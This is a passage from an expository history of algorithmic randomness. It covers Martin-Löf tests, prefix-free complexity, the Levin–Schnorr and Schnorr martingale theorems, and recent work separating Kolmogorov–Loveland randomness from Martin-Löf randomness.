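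To test for biased frequency, let U_m contain every sequence in which, for some n ≥ 6m, at least three quarters of the first n bits are 1s. An algorithm can list the suitable prefixes by going through all strings of length 6m or more. To bound the measure, we can use a gambler who starts with one unit of capital and always stakes half the current capital on the next bit being 1. Each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.5, and each 0 halves it. Three 1s and a 0 multiply it by 1.6875, so after n bits of which at least three quarters are 1s, the capital is at least 1.6875^(n/4). For n ≥ 6m this is more than 2^m. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 2^m is at most 2^-m, so the measure of U_m is also at most 2^-m, as required. A sequence in which the proportion of 1s approaches 0.8 lies in every U_m and so fails the test. To detect a smaller bias, such as a proportion of 0.51, we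 need smaller stakes and longer prefixes.

We can also build a test that Ville's one-sided sequences fail. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that the 1s never fall behind the 0s in n tosses is at most √(2/(πn)) when n is even. For n = 4^m this is less than 2^-m. Let U_m be the set of sequences in which the 1s never fall behind during the first 4^m bits. For m = 5, this covers the first 1,024 bits, and U_5 has measure about 0.025, below the permitted 1/32. In Ville's sequence the 1s never fall behind, so it lies in every U_m.

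### The universal test

There are infinitely many tests, but Martin-Löf proved that one of them does the work of all the others.

His construction begins with a list of all tests. An algorithm can list the programs that take a number m and produce prefixes, but it cannot tell which of them will stay within measure 2^-m. We therefore run each program and, for each m, accept its prefixes until one would push their total measure above 2^-m. We reject that prefix and every later one for that m. This leaves the output of programs that stay within the limits unchanged and trims the output of the others to fit. The resulting list V^1, V^2, V^3, … contains every test and nothing else.

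Supervision works because a list of prefixes that stops early is still a list of prefixes. It does not work for computable selection rules, because a rule must give an answer for every string, and no algorithm can list all and only the programs that do.

Now let U_m be the union of V^1_{m+1}, V^2_{m+2}, V^3_{m+3} and so on, taking from the i-th test the set whose level is i steps stricter. The measure of U_m is at most

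2^-(m+1) + 2^-(m+2) + 2^-(m+3) + … = 2^-m,

and an algorithm can list all the prefixes by dovetailing, so U is itself a test. If a sequence fails V^i, it lies in V^i_{m+i} for every m, and so in every U_m. It therefore fails U. If the test for leading zeros is third on the list, for instance, U_10 contains every sequence that begins with thirteen zeros.

This is the same sum used earlier to show that a union of countably many sets of measure zero has measure zero. Here, an algorithm can also produce the covers for the union. The sequences that fail at least one test are exactly those that fail U, and they form the largest set that any Martin-Löf test can exclude. Bienvenu and Shen conclude that every random sequence has a given property if and only if some test excludes all the sequences that lack it. Mathematicians often say that "a random sequence" has equally many 0s and 1s in the long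 run when they mean that the exceptions have measure zero. Under Martin-Löf's definition, such a statement is usually true of every random sequence.

Listing the programs in a different order gives a different universal test. The two tests may reject a given prefix at different levels, but the levels never differ by more than a constant. Although this constant can matter for twenty tosses, it doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence counts as random, because any sequence that fails one universal test also fails the other. Martin-Löf had wanted a definition with this property.

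### What became of collectives

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is a collective in Church's sense with p = 1/2. The proof applies the frequency tests to the bits selected by a computable selection rule instead of to the whole sequence. The converse is false because Ville's one-sided sequences are collectives in Church's sense, but Martin-Löf's definition excludes them along with all other sequences that violate the law of the iterated logarithm.

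To cover tosses of a coin with unknown bias, Martin-Löf wanted a definition of randomness that did not start from a probability. He changed the condition on the size of the sets so that, among the strings of length n with exactly s 1s, a test may reject at most a fraction 2^-m at level m. Such a test can reject a string because of the positions of its 1s, but not because of their number. He called the sequences that pass all these tests Bernoulli sequences and identified them with von Mises's collectives. He then proved that the proportion of 1s in every Bernoulli sequence approaches a limit, which von Mises had assumed as an axiom.

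He also proved that this limit can be 0 only if the sequence contains no 1s. Among the strings of length n with s 1s, a fraction s/n begin with a 1, so a test may reject at level m every string that begins with a 1 and has a proportion of 1s of at most 2^-m. If a sequence begins with a 1 and its proportion of 1s tends to 0, the test rejects it at every level. A similar test works when the first 1 comes later. Von Mises had explicitly allowed events with limiting frequency 0 to occur. Martin-Löf suspected him of straining his intuition to protect a "somewhat arbitrary definition of randomness".

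The definition for fair coins assumes the fair-coin measure and uses it to define which sequences are random, so it cannot provide the foundation for probability that von Mises wanted from collectives.

The definition also does not mention program length or betting. (The gambler in the frequency test only helped to estimate a measure, and any other estimate would have worked.) For finite strings, however, Martin-Löf proved that tests are closely connected to program length. A finite test may reject at most 2^(n−m) strings of length n at level m, where U_m is the set of rejected strings, and there is again a universal test. He showed that the strictest level at which the universal test rejects a string x of n bits differs by at most a constant from n − C(x | n), where C(x | n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a machine that also receives n.

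One half of the proof is the counting argument, which shows that few enough strings are compressible by more than m bits for them to form level m of a test. The other half uses the fact that there are 2^(n−m) programs of n − m bits, enough to give each string in U_m its own. Rejecting a finite string and compressing it are therefore nearly the same thing, and Martin-Löf described the universal test for finite strings as merely a useful reformulation of Kolmogorov's idea. He had no such theorem for infinite sequences. The complexity dips had ruled out the obvious condition on the complexity of prefixes, and in 1966 nobody had one that picked out exactly his random sequences.

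## Proofs that three definitions pick out the same sequences, 1970–1976

The condition on prefixes that Martin-Löf had looked for exists, but it needs a different measure of complexity. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Gregory Chaitin removed the dips in complexity by restricting which strings count as programs. With that restriction, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when none of its prefixes has a program shorter than the prefix by more than some fixed number of bits. Schnorr also proved that these are the sequences on which no betting strategy of a certain kind succeeds.

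The example throughout will be a sequence made by tossing a fair coin forever and writing down every result twice, so that the tosses 1, 0, 0, 1 give 11000011. Half the bits of this doubled sequence are unpredictable, but every second bit repeats the one before it. A Martin-Löf test detects this repetition. Let U_m contain all sequences whose first m pairs are each 00 or 11. Each pair matches with probability 1/2, so U_m has measure 2^-m, which is 1/1,024 for ten pairs. The doubled sequence lies in every U_m and is therefore not random.

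### Programs that mark their own end

Plain complexity dips because a machine can get information from the length of its program, and plain complexity doesn't count that information. Levin described the same fault to Kolmogorov in a letter that Bienvenu and Shen print in translation. If we choose a length at random from 1 to 2^100 and toss a fair coin that many times, each result of n bits has probability 2^-(n+100), so a typical one should have complexity of about n + 100. But its plain complexity is at most n plus a constant, so every possible result looks too simple by about 100 bits.

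In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin compared a computer to the decoder at the receiving end of a communication line, which has to separate successive messages that arrive as a stream of bits. His machine reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time and never backwards. The computation counts only if the machine halts on the last bit of the program, and nothing on the tape marks that bit as the last. So no valid program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would halt at the end of the shorter one.

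A set of strings is prefix-free if none of them is the beginning of another, and a machine is prefix-free if its valid programs form such a set. An algorithm can list all prefix-free machines by running every machine and rejecting any program that is a beginning or an extension of one already accepted. Let M_0, M_1, M_2, … now stand for this list. The rule U(1^e 0 p) = M_e(p) defines a universal prefix-free machine. The prefix-free complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. The proof of the invariance theorem also works for K without changes.

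Programs become slightly longer under this restriction. One program for a string x of n bits consists of n in binary with every digit doubled, then 01, then x. The machine reads n from the pairs of equal digits, reaches the unequal pair 01, and then reads exactly n more bits. For a string of 1,000 bits, this program has 20 + 2 + 1,000 = 1,022 bits, plus a constant. If n has a shorter program, that program can replace the doubled digits and the 01, so in general K(x) is at most n + K(n) plus a constant. Chaitin proved that most strings of n bits come close to this bound.

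The trick that worked against plain complexity saves nothing once the extra bits are counted. The machine V printed the first m + N bits of a sequence from a program of N bits, because the program's length, N, encoded the first m bits. A prefix-free machine would also need N in the program. Since N and the first m bits can be computed from each other, describing N takes as many bits as describing the first m bits, up to a constant.

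In return for the longer programs we get the Kraft inequality, a standard tool of information theory. If the programs p form a prefix-free set and |p| is the length of p, then

Σ 2^-|p| ≤ 1.

To see why, toss a fair coin forever. The tosses begin with a particular program p with probability 2^-|p|. They cannot begin with two different programs from the set, because one of the two would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore belong to mutually exclusive events and add up to at most 1. If we keep just one shortest program for each string, we get

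Σ 2^-K(x) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all finite strings x. For plain complexity the corresponding sum is infinite. Every string of n bits has C(x) ≤ n + b for some constant b, so the 2^n strings of length n contribute at least 2^-b between them, and they do so for every n.

### Compressible prefixes form a test

Write X↾n for the first n bits of X. The Levin–Schnorr theorem states that X is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is some c such that

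K(X↾n) ≥ n − c for all n.

Suppose first that X has no such c. Then for every m, some program shortens some prefix of X by more than m bits. Let U_m be the set of all sequences that have a prefix x with K(x) < |x| − m. An algorithm can list these prefixes by dovetailing all programs and writing down x whenever a program shorter than |x| − m prints it. For each x on the list, 2^-|x| is less than 2^-m · 2^-K(x), so the measure of U_m is at most

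Σ 2^-|x| ≤ 2^-m Σ 2^-K(x) ≤ 2^-m.

The sets U_m therefore form a Martin-Löf test. X lies in all of them, so it fails the test and is not random.

Only the last inequality needs prefix-free programs. The counting argument for plain complexity limits only how many strings of each length can be compressed. Compressible strings of different lengths can be prefixes of different sequences, and together they may cover every sequence.

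The same sum gives a sharper result, which Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic Tests and Randomness with Respect to a Class of Measures*, call the Miller–Yu "ample excess" lemma. For each sequence X, add up 2^(n − K(X↾n)) over all n. Averaged over fair coin tosses, this total is

Σ 2^-|x| · 2^(|x| − K(x)) = Σ 2^-K(x) ≤ 1,

so it is finite for almost every X. In fact it is finite exactly when X is random. The terms of a finite sum of this kind tend to 0, so for a random sequence K(X↾n) − n tends to infinity. The complexity of the prefixes still rises and falls, but in the long run even its low points are above n.

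A sequence X can fail to be random even if K(X↾n) is at least n for infinitely many n. Appending a long run of 0s to any string makes its complexity fall far below its length. Some continuation of the resulting string has complexity at least its own length, because otherwise the sum of 2^-K(x) over all continuations x would be infinite. Alternating these two steps, with longer and longer runs of 0s, produces a nonrandom sequence with infinitely many incompressible prefixes.

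### A test yields short programs

For the other half of the theorem, suppose X fails a test U_1, U_2, U_3, …. We must find short programs for its prefixes. The test gives us a list of strings, and we calculate a target program length for each. The Kraft–Chaitin construction then builds a machine with programs of those lengths for those strings.

Suppose an algorithm produces requests one at a time, where the i-th request is for a program of length n_i that prints the string x_i. If the sum of 2^-n_i over all requests is at most 1, a single prefix-free machine can satisfy every request, and we can choose each program before seeing the next request.

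We can picture programs as pieces of a stick of length 1. Programs that begin with 0 occupy the left half, those that begin with 00 the left quarter, and so on, so a program of n bits takes up a piece of length 2^-n. We fill each request by cutting from the left end of the leftmost free piece that is long enough. Suppose the requests are for lengths 2, 3, 1 and 3. The first gets the program 00, which leaves the piece 01, of length 1/4, and the piece 1, of length 1/2. The second gets 010, leaving 011 and 1. The third gets 1, and the fourth gets 011, which uses up the stick. If we had given the second request the program 100, no one-bit program would have been left for the third, even though 5/8 of the stick was still free.

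Chaitin credits the proof that the rule never fails to Nicholas Pippenger. The free pieces always have different lengths, each a power of 1/2, with the shortest on the left. Suppose a request arrives for a piece of length 2^-n and every free piece is shorter. Different powers of 1/2 below 2^-n add up to less than 2^-n, so less than 2^-n of the stick is left and the request would push the total above 1, which we assumed cannot happen. If some free piece is long enough, we cut from the shortest such piece. The rest of that piece divides into pieces of lengths 2^-n, 2^-(n−1) and so on, up to half the original piece. No other free piece has any of these lengths, so the free pieces still all have different lengths.

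Now we can apply the construction to the test. First we arrange that the prefixes in the list for each U_m do not overlap. When a new prefix overlaps earlier ones, we replace it with longer prefixes that cover only the part that is new. The prefixes x in the list for U_2m then satisfy Σ 2^-|x| ≤ 2^-2m. For each of them we request a program of length |x| − m. For a given m, these requests use

Σ 2^-(|x| − m) = 2^m Σ 2^-|x| ≤ 2^m · 2^-2m = 2^-m

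of the stick. Over m = 1, 2, 3, … they use at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so some prefix-free machine satisfies them all. The universal machine imitates it at a fixed cost of d bits, which gives

K(x) ≤ |x| − m + d

for every x in the list for U_2m. Since X lies in every U_2m, it has for every m a prefix that some program shortens by at least m − d bits. No c can satisfy the condition in the theorem, and the proof is complete.

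For the doubled sequence, we can write the programs directly. A program that prints the first m pairs contains m, in the form that marks its own end, and one bit from each pair. A prefix of 2,000 bits has 1,000 pairs, so its program has 1,022 bits plus a constant. The list for U_1000 consists of 2,000-bit prefixes, and the general construction saves less by giving each a program of 1,500 bits plus a constant. Both methods work because the theorem requires only that the savings grow without bound.

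The theorem lets us turn facts about tests into facts about program length. Suppose we rearrange the bits of a sequence by a computable rule. Fair coin tosses are still fair in the new order, so rearranging turns Martin-Löf tests into Martin-Löf tests. The largest saving on any prefix of a random sequence therefore changes by at most a constant that depends on the rule. Bienvenu and colleagues know of no direct proof of this, and an easy one seems unlikely because the rearranged sequence may have quite different prefixes.

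### From tests to betting strategies, and back

Ville had proposed betting strategies as the way to define randomness but left it vague which ones to use. Schnorr used lower semicomputable strategies, whose capital after each string of outcomes an algorithm can approximate from below. He also considered gamblers who may throw money away. A function d that is never negative is a supermartingale if

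2d(σ) ≥ d(σ0) + d(σ1)

for every string σ. Schnorr's theorem is that X is Martin-Löf random if and only if no lower semicomputable supermartingale succeeds on it.

Suppose a lower semicomputable supermartingale d succeeds on X. We can divide its values by a whole number so that the starting capital is at most 1. Let U_m contain every sequence with a prefix σ for which d(σ) > 2^m. An algorithm can list these prefixes, because once an approximation from below exceeds 2^m, the true value does too. Ville's inequality also holds for supermartingales, since their average capital never rises, so the measure of U_m is at most 2^-m. The capital is unbounded along X, so X lies in every U_m and fails the test.

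To go the other way, we start with a test that X fails and build a strategy from conditional probabilities. For each m, define d_m(σ) as the probability that endless fair tosses produce a member of U_m, given that they begin with σ. In symbols, with μ for the fair-coin measure and [σ] for the set of sequences that begin with σ,

d_m(σ) = μ(U_m ∩ [σ]) / 2^-|σ|.

After σ, the next toss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so d_m(σ) is the average of d_m(σ0) and d_m(σ1), which makes d_m a martingale. Its starting capital is the measure of U_m, which is at most 2^-m. Once the outcomes so far begin with a string from the list for U_m, every continuation lies in U_m, so the capital is 1.

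The gambler plays all these strategies at once, with total capital

d = d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + …,

which starts at no more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Since X lies in every U_m, a long enough prefix of X includes prefixes from the lists for U_1, U_2, …, U_k. At that point the first k strategies each hold 1, so the total is at least k. This works for every k, so d succeeds on X. It is also lower semicomputable, because each new prefix in a list can only raise the conditional probabilities. This gambler never throws money away, so the theorem remains true if we replace "supermartingale" with "martingale".

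On the doubled sequence, the general strategy makes money slowly. The martingale d_m starts with 2^-m, doubles with each matching pair until it holds 1, and then stops betting. After ten pairs, the first ten martingales hold 1 each and the others hold 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 between them, so the total is 11. A gambler who has noticed the pattern can do much better by betting nothing on the first bit of each pair and everything on the second bit matching it. This doubles the capital with each pair, so a starting capital of 1 becomes 1,024 after twenty bits.

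| Bits of the doubled sequence | Measure of the test set | Length of the direct program, without the constant | Capital of the direct strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^-10 | 20 | 2^10 |
| 200 | 2^-100 | 116 | 2^100 |
| 2,000 | 2^-1000 | 1,022 | 2^1000 |

At twenty bits, the test and the strategy already give strong evidence against a fair coin, but the program saves nothing, because stating the number of pairs uses up the ten bits saved. At 2,000 bits, the program saves 978 bits, less the constant, and the bits needed to state the number of pairs hardly matter.

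We can also turn programs into bets without constructing a test first. For every string x, a gambler sets aside a share 2^-K(x) of the starting capital and bets all of it on each bit of x in turn, stopping when x ends. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most 1. If the sequence begins with x, that share doubles |x| times and grows to 2^(|x| − K(x)) times the starting capital. So if a program shortens a prefix by m bits, the gambler can multiply the starting capital by 2^m.

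Bienvenu and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. Alice chooses an infinite sequence, and Bob names a finite string without seeing it. If Bob's string has n bits and Alice's sequence begins with it, Alice pays Bob 2^n. If Alice chooses her bits by tossing a fair coin, she loses 1 on average whatever string Bob names. But Bob can name each string x with probability proportional to 2^-K(x), or name none. His average gain is then infinite exactly when Alice's sequence is not random.

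### Who proved which version

Levin and Schnorr both first proved the Levin–Schnorr theorem for a measure now usually called monotone complexity. Textbooks usually state the theorem in terms of K instead. Franklin and Porter write that Levin and Schnorr worked with prefix-free complexity, but the original papers contradict that account.

Schnorr's martingale theorem came first. Schnorr had learned of Martin-Löf's work through notes from lectures Martin-Löf gave in Erlangen. He had not read Ville's book and learned of martingales from other sources. According to Bienvenu and Shen, Schnorr's book, which grew out of lectures he gave in 1970, was the first work to use martingales in connection with algorithmic randomness.

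Schnorr proved the equivalence with program length in *The Process Complexity and Effective Random Tests*, presented at a computer science conference in Denver in May 1972. He argued that a machine describing a sequence should proceed in the direction of the sequence, just as someone who wants to understand a book does not read it backwards, because the early parts help with the later ones. He called a machine a process if lengthening a program can add to its output but never change what the machine has already printed. The machine V that caused the dips is not a process, because one more bit of program can change the beginning of its output.

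Schnorr took the process complexity of a string to be the length of its shortest program on a universal process. One program may now be the beginning of another, so limiting how many strings can be compressed takes a different argument. If neither of two strings is the beginning of the other, then neither of their programs is the beginning of the other. If a set of strings, none the beginning of another, had total measure above 2^-m, and each string had a program at least m bits shorter than itself, those programs would have total measure above 1, which is impossible. For the converse, Schnorr packed the programs as tightly as possible, much as Chaitin later did. Copying the input is a process, so process complexity never exceeds the length by more than a constant. A sequence is therefore random exactly when the process complexity of its first n bits stays within a constant of n.

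Levin had reached a similar result earlier but published it later. In letters to Kolmogorov, which Bienvenu and Shen date to between August 1970 and January 1971, he stated a criterion for randomness in terms of monotone algorithms. The definition in the letters needed a small correction, which he made in print. The journal received his paper *The concept of a random sequence* (Levin 1973) on 1 July 1972, two months after the Denver conference. Levin's version of complexity differed slightly from Schnorr's, and Schnorr later adopted it.

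Levin had also come close to the betting definition without mentioning betting. Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey introduced semimeasures, which give the probabilities of the outputs of a machine that tosses coins, prints bits one by one and may stop at any point. If Q(σ) is the probability that the output begins with σ, then Q(σ) is at least Q(σ0) + Q(σ1), because the machine may print σ and then stop. Dividing Q(σ) by 2^-|σ| gives a supermartingale, and every supermartingale with starting capital 1 arises in this way. For example, the direct strategy for the doubled sequence comes from a machine that prints each toss twice. Its output has probability 1/2 of beginning with 11, compared with 1/4 for fair coin tosses, so the gambler's capital after 11 is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2.

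Levin proved that one lower semicomputable semimeasure is at least as large as any other, up to a constant factor. He told Kolmogorov that a sequence is random exactly when the ratio of this semimeasure to the supposed probability stays bounded over the sequence's prefixes. This is equivalent to Schnorr's supermartingale theorem. Levin preferred his form because the same semimeasure works for every computable probability distribution, including those for biased coins.

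Levin defined a version of prefix-free complexity in his 1971 thesis, using probabilities instead of programs. The reviewers approved the thesis, but the council in Novosibirsk rejected it and recorded his "unclear political position", which blocked a scientific career in the Soviet Union. On a friend's advice, he published what he could while journals still accepted his work, in short papers that stated many results without proof. He and Peter Gács, who had worked with him in Moscow, each published a definition of prefix-free complexity in 1974. For details, Levin's paper referred to another of his, which appeared only in 1976.

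Chaitin arrived at the same measure independently. His paper, submitted in April 1974, contained the first published proof that the definition by programs agrees with the definition by probabilities. He also proposed calling a sequence random if K(X↾n) ≥ n − c for some c and all n. He reported that Schnorr, who had refereed the paper, had shown in a private communication that this is equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition. Chaitin did not print a proof, and according to Bienvenu and colleagues the first published proof appeared in a later work. It therefore seems fairest to credit Schnorr with the martingale theorem, Schnorr and Levin independently with the theorem for monotone complexity, and Chaitin and Schnorr together with the theorem for K.

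### The same kind of approximation in all three definitions

The proofs work because all three definitions rely on lower semicomputable quantities: the measure of each set in a test, the value of 2^-K(x) and the gambler's capital. Each direction of each proof turns one approximation from below into another, and we never need to know how close an approximation is to its final value.

The step from tests to strategies fails if we allow only computable strategies, whose capital an algorithm can calculate to any desired accuracy. The capital d_m(σ) is the probability that a sequence starting with σ is in U_m. An algorithm may have found prefixes that cover a tenth of the continuations of σ, but it may or may not find more later, so it cannot calculate the capital or the right stake on the next bit. Schnorr saw no good reason to require approximations from below but not from above, and the stricter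 conditions he preferred lead to other classes of sequences. The theorems show that tests, programs and bets agree under the weaker standard of effectiveness, but not that it is the right standard.

### Why every universal machine gives the same random sequences

The Levin–Schnorr theorem mentions a universal machine, since K depends on one, but the class of random sequences does not depend on it. Let U and V be universal prefix-free machines whose complexities K_U and K_V never differ by more than k. If K_U(X↾n) ≥ n − c for all n, then

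K_V(X↾n) ≥ n − (c + k) for all n.

X therefore satisfies the condition on both machines, though perhaps with different constants. The condition requires only that some c exist, so c can be increased by the constant from the invariance theorem.

The choice of machine does not change which sequences are random. For any random sequence X, there is a universal machine that prints the first million bits of X when the program is the single bit 0. On this machine c must be at least 999,999, but X still satisfies the condition because the savings on its prefixes stay bounded. No choice of machine can make the doubled sequence random either. On U, the savings on its prefixes grow without bound, and changing to V can remove at most k bits of any saving.

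The other two definitions absorb constants in a similar way. A gambler succeeds if the capital is unbounded, so dividing it by a thousand does not affect whether the gambler succeeds. A sequence fails a test only if the test rejects it at every level. Martin-Löf's definition relies only on what algorithms can list, not on a universal machine, so the theorem gives a second proof that the class of random sequences is the same for every universal machine.

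Individual random sequences can still depend on the machine. Chaitin considered the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. This number, which he later called Ω, is the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that halt. We can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel, but its binary digits form a random sequence. Given the first n digits, we run the programs until the sum for those that have halted reaches the number these digits represent, and is therefore within 2^-n of Ω. A program of fewer than n bits that has not halted by then never will, because it would add more than 2^-n. We can therefore find every string that a program of fewer than n bits prints, and then print a different string. That string has complexity at least n, but we computed it from the first n digits of Ω with a fixed number of extra bits. So K(Ω↾n) ≥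 n − c for some c. A different universal machine generally has a different Ω, but each of these sequences is random whichever machine we use to measure its complexity.

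## Definitions that pick out different sequences, 1971–2026

Schnorr's martingale theorem gave him a reason to doubt Martin-Löf's definition. In a 1971 book, he objected that nobody could play the lower semicomputable strategies the theorem requires, because a gambler has to put down a definite stake before the next toss. Suppose the approximations so far put the capital at 3 now, 2 after a 0 and 4 after a 1. The gambler should then stake 1 on the next bit being 1. Later the algorithm finds more prefixes for its test and the figures become 4.5, 5 and 4, so the right bet is now 0.5 on a 0. More revisions may follow, and the algorithm never indicates that the figures are final. Petrović (2026) points out in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* that with a computable martingale, making a bet immediately fixes the capital for both outcomes.

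Schnorr proposed two definitions that meet the objection. A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale succeeds on it. A sequence is Schnorr random if it passes every Schnorr test. A Schnorr test is a Martin-Löf test for which an algorithm can also calculate the measure of each set U_m to any accuracy. The tests for leading zeros and for doubled bits are Schnorr tests, because their sets have measure exactly 2^-m. The universal test is not a Schnorr test, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still add prefixes.

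Computable randomness and Schnorr randomness lack the universal test that Martin-Löf's definition has. Given any computable martingale, one can build a sequence by always adding a bit on which its capital does not rise. The martingale never wins on this sequence, but the sequence is computable, so another gambler can work out every bit and bet everything on it. No single computable martingale therefore succeeds on every sequence on which some computable martingale succeeds. For a similar reason, there is no universal Schnorr test.

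### A computably random sequence with very short programs

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Schnorr tests miss some computable betting strategies that win too slowly, meaning that their capital eventually stays below any given computable function that increases without bound.

To separate computable from Martin-Löf randomness, we build a sequence X on which no computable martingale succeeds but whose prefixes have very short programs. We can consider only martingales whose values are fractions that an algorithm calculates exactly. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that compute martingales, so we assume we are given one bit of advice per program to indicate whether it does.

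When X reaches length 2^n, we look at the n-th program. If it computes a martingale, we add that martingale to a running total, multiplied by a weight small enough to keep the total below 2. Between these lengths, we extend X by a bit on which the total does not rise. Such a bit always exists because the game is fair. The total therefore stays below 2, so every martingale in it has bounded capital on X. Every computable martingale is eventually added, so X is computably random.

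But a program can print the first 1,048,576 bits of X using only about 20 bits of advice, a few bits to mark where the advice ends, and a constant number of additional bits. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, X is not Martin-Löf random.

Petrović uses a version of this textbook construction that also defeats partial strategies, which may fail to produce a bet. If some string makes the n-th strategy fail in this way while keeping the total below 2, the advice specifies that string, and appending it to X permanently eliminates the strategy.

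### Letting the gambler choose the order

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness keeps Schnorr's requirement that betting strategies be computable but lets the gambler choose the order in which to read the bits. At each step of a Kolmogorov–Loveland strategy, the gambler chooses a position not yet read, stakes part of the capital on its bit and then sees the bit. The position and stake can depend on everything seen so far, and the gambler can read a bit without betting on it. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no computable strategy of this kind wins unbounded capital on it.

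Kolmogorov and Donald Loveland had independently proposed selection rules that can read the bits of a sequence in any order. These rules test only the frequency of 1s among the selected bits. Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998), in *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, let betting strategies read the bits in any order too. They called a sequence "unpredictable" if no computable strategy of this kind can win unlimited money by betting on its bits.

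*Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity* (Merkle, Miller and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of how much the order of reading can matter. Each computably enumerable set W defines a sequence with a 1 in position n exactly when n is in W. No finite team of computable gamblers who read from left to right can win on all these sequences. The sum of their capitals would be a computable martingale, which loses on some computable sequence, and every computable sequence comes from a computably enumerable set.

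Two gamblers are enough if one can choose the order in which to read the bits. The first reads from left to right and always stakes two thirds of the capital on 0. This strategy wins if fewer than a quarter of the bits in infinitely many prefixes are 1s. The second gambler divides the positions into blocks, each at least five times as long as the one before, and assigns every program infinitely many blocks and a share of the capital. When a program lists a position in one of its own blocks, the gambler goes to that position and stakes the program's whole share on a 1.

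If the program for W lists infinitely many positions in its own blocks, its share doubles infinitely often. Otherwise, all but finitely many of its blocks contain only 0s. In any prefix that ends with one of these all-0 blocks, at most a fifth of the bits are 1s, so the gambler who bets on 0 wins. The two gamblers cannot merge their strategies because they read the bits in different orders. Merkle and colleagues prove that no single Kolmogorov–Loveland strategy wins on all these sequences.

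Choosing the order in which to read the bits helps a gambler only if some bits can be left unread forever. If a computable strategy eventually reads every position of every sequence, then some computable left-to-right strategy wins on every sequence where the first strategy wins.

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random. Ville's inequality holds for any reading order, so the earlier proof that turns a winning strategy into a Martin-Löf test still works. The converse was one of the main open problems in the field. If it held, gamblers who always know their stakes would detect everything that Martin-Löf tests detect, and Merkle and colleagues wrote that this would be a striking argument against Schnorr's criticism. Most researchers expected the two notions to differ, but for years the results made any difference look smaller.

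### How close the two notions came

Muchnik showed that a sequence X is not Kolmogorov–Loveland random if some computable function gives, for every c, the length of a prefix of X that can be compressed by at least c bits, because a gambler can exploit those prefixes. A sequence could therefore be Kolmogorov–Loveland random but not Martin-Löf random only if no computable function gives such lengths.

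Merkle and colleagues extended the idea behind Muchnik's proof to any computable way of splitting a sequence into two infinite parts. If the sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, at least one part is Martin-Löf random.

For the proof, suppose that neither the even-numbered nor the odd-numbered bits are Martin-Löf random. Each half fails a test, so for every level m the test for that half eventually lists one of its prefixes. At infinitely many levels, the prefix of one half, say the even one, is listed no earlier than the prefix of the other. The gambler reads the even half without betting until its prefix appears at level m, then stops the list for the odd half. This leaves finitely many prefixes with a known total measure, so the gambler can calculate exactly how much to stake on each. At those infinitely many levels, the stopped list contains the right prefix.

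This theorem also separates Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from computable randomness. There is a computably random sequence whose first n bits have complexity at most n/3 plus a constant. The first n bits of either half come from the first 2n bits of the whole, so their complexity is at most about 2n/3. This is too low for either half to be Martin-Löf random, so the whole sequence is not Kolmogorov–Loveland random.

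In October 2026 Petrović showed that a second half is not needed in some cases. One of his selection rules starts at position 1 and moves from position p to position 2p if the bit there is 0, or to 2p + 1 if it is 1, so different histories always lead to different positions. If X is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, the bits read along this path form a Martin-Löf random sequence. The same holds for every computable rule that always moves to later positions and never selects the same position after two different histories.

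The evidence on the other side came from attempts to prove equality. *Kolmogorov-Loveland betting strategies lose the Betting game on open sets* (Petrović, 2024) compares Kolmogorov–Loveland strategies with more general bets. In these bets, the gambler divides the sequences still in play into any two sets, each given by finitely many prefixes. If the sets have probabilities 1/8 and 7/8, a winning $1 bet on the smaller set earns $7. The gambler can wait for a Martin-Löf test to list some prefixes and then bet that the sequence begins with one of them. All the stakes are computable, and a single such strategy wins on every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random.

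Schnorr's objection therefore has an answer if we allow such bets. On some sequences, though, a gambler using this universal strategy can bet forever without narrowing the possibilities to a set of measure zero. Two strategies that avoid this are also enough.

Proofs that general bets match Martin-Löf randomness all had the same form. They gave finitely many strategies, at least one of which reaches any chosen capital on each sequence in a sufficiently small open set. Petrović proved that Kolmogorov–Loveland strategies cannot do this. He described a game in which a Chooser adds sets of prefixes with total measure below 2^-k, while a Gambler extends countably many strategies one bet at a time. The Chooser can always leave a sequence on which every strategy stays below a bound fixed in advance. This did not yet separate the notions, because a sequence that is not Martin-Löf random must lie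 in every level of one test, and different values of k might need different sequences.

### Three bits and a parity equation

In November 2026, Liu and Meng found sequences that are Kolmogorov–Loveland random but not Martin-Löf random (*Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*). They constructed a probability distribution that produces a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence with probability one, although every sequence it can produce fails one fixed Martin-Löf test.

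Two bits are chosen by fair coin tosses, and a third is set so that the number of 1s is even. The possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the bits look like independent fair tosses, but together they determine the third. A test can check the parity once all three bits are visible. A gambler can read two of the bits, stake everything on the third and double the capital, but only by identifying which three positions belong together before reading the last one.

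If we hide the triple among a million positions, there are about 1.7 × 10^17 possible triples, and a gambler who reads the positions in order cannot tell which bit completes the right one. But a test cannot identify the triple afterwards either, because about half of all triples of fair bits have an even number of 1s. For a test to detect the pattern without the gambler profiting from it, we need many equations at once.

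### Equations with short descriptions

Fair coin tosses satisfy a system of r independent parity equations on a finite block of positions with probability 2^-r. If r is large, a test can accept many candidate systems and still have small measure.

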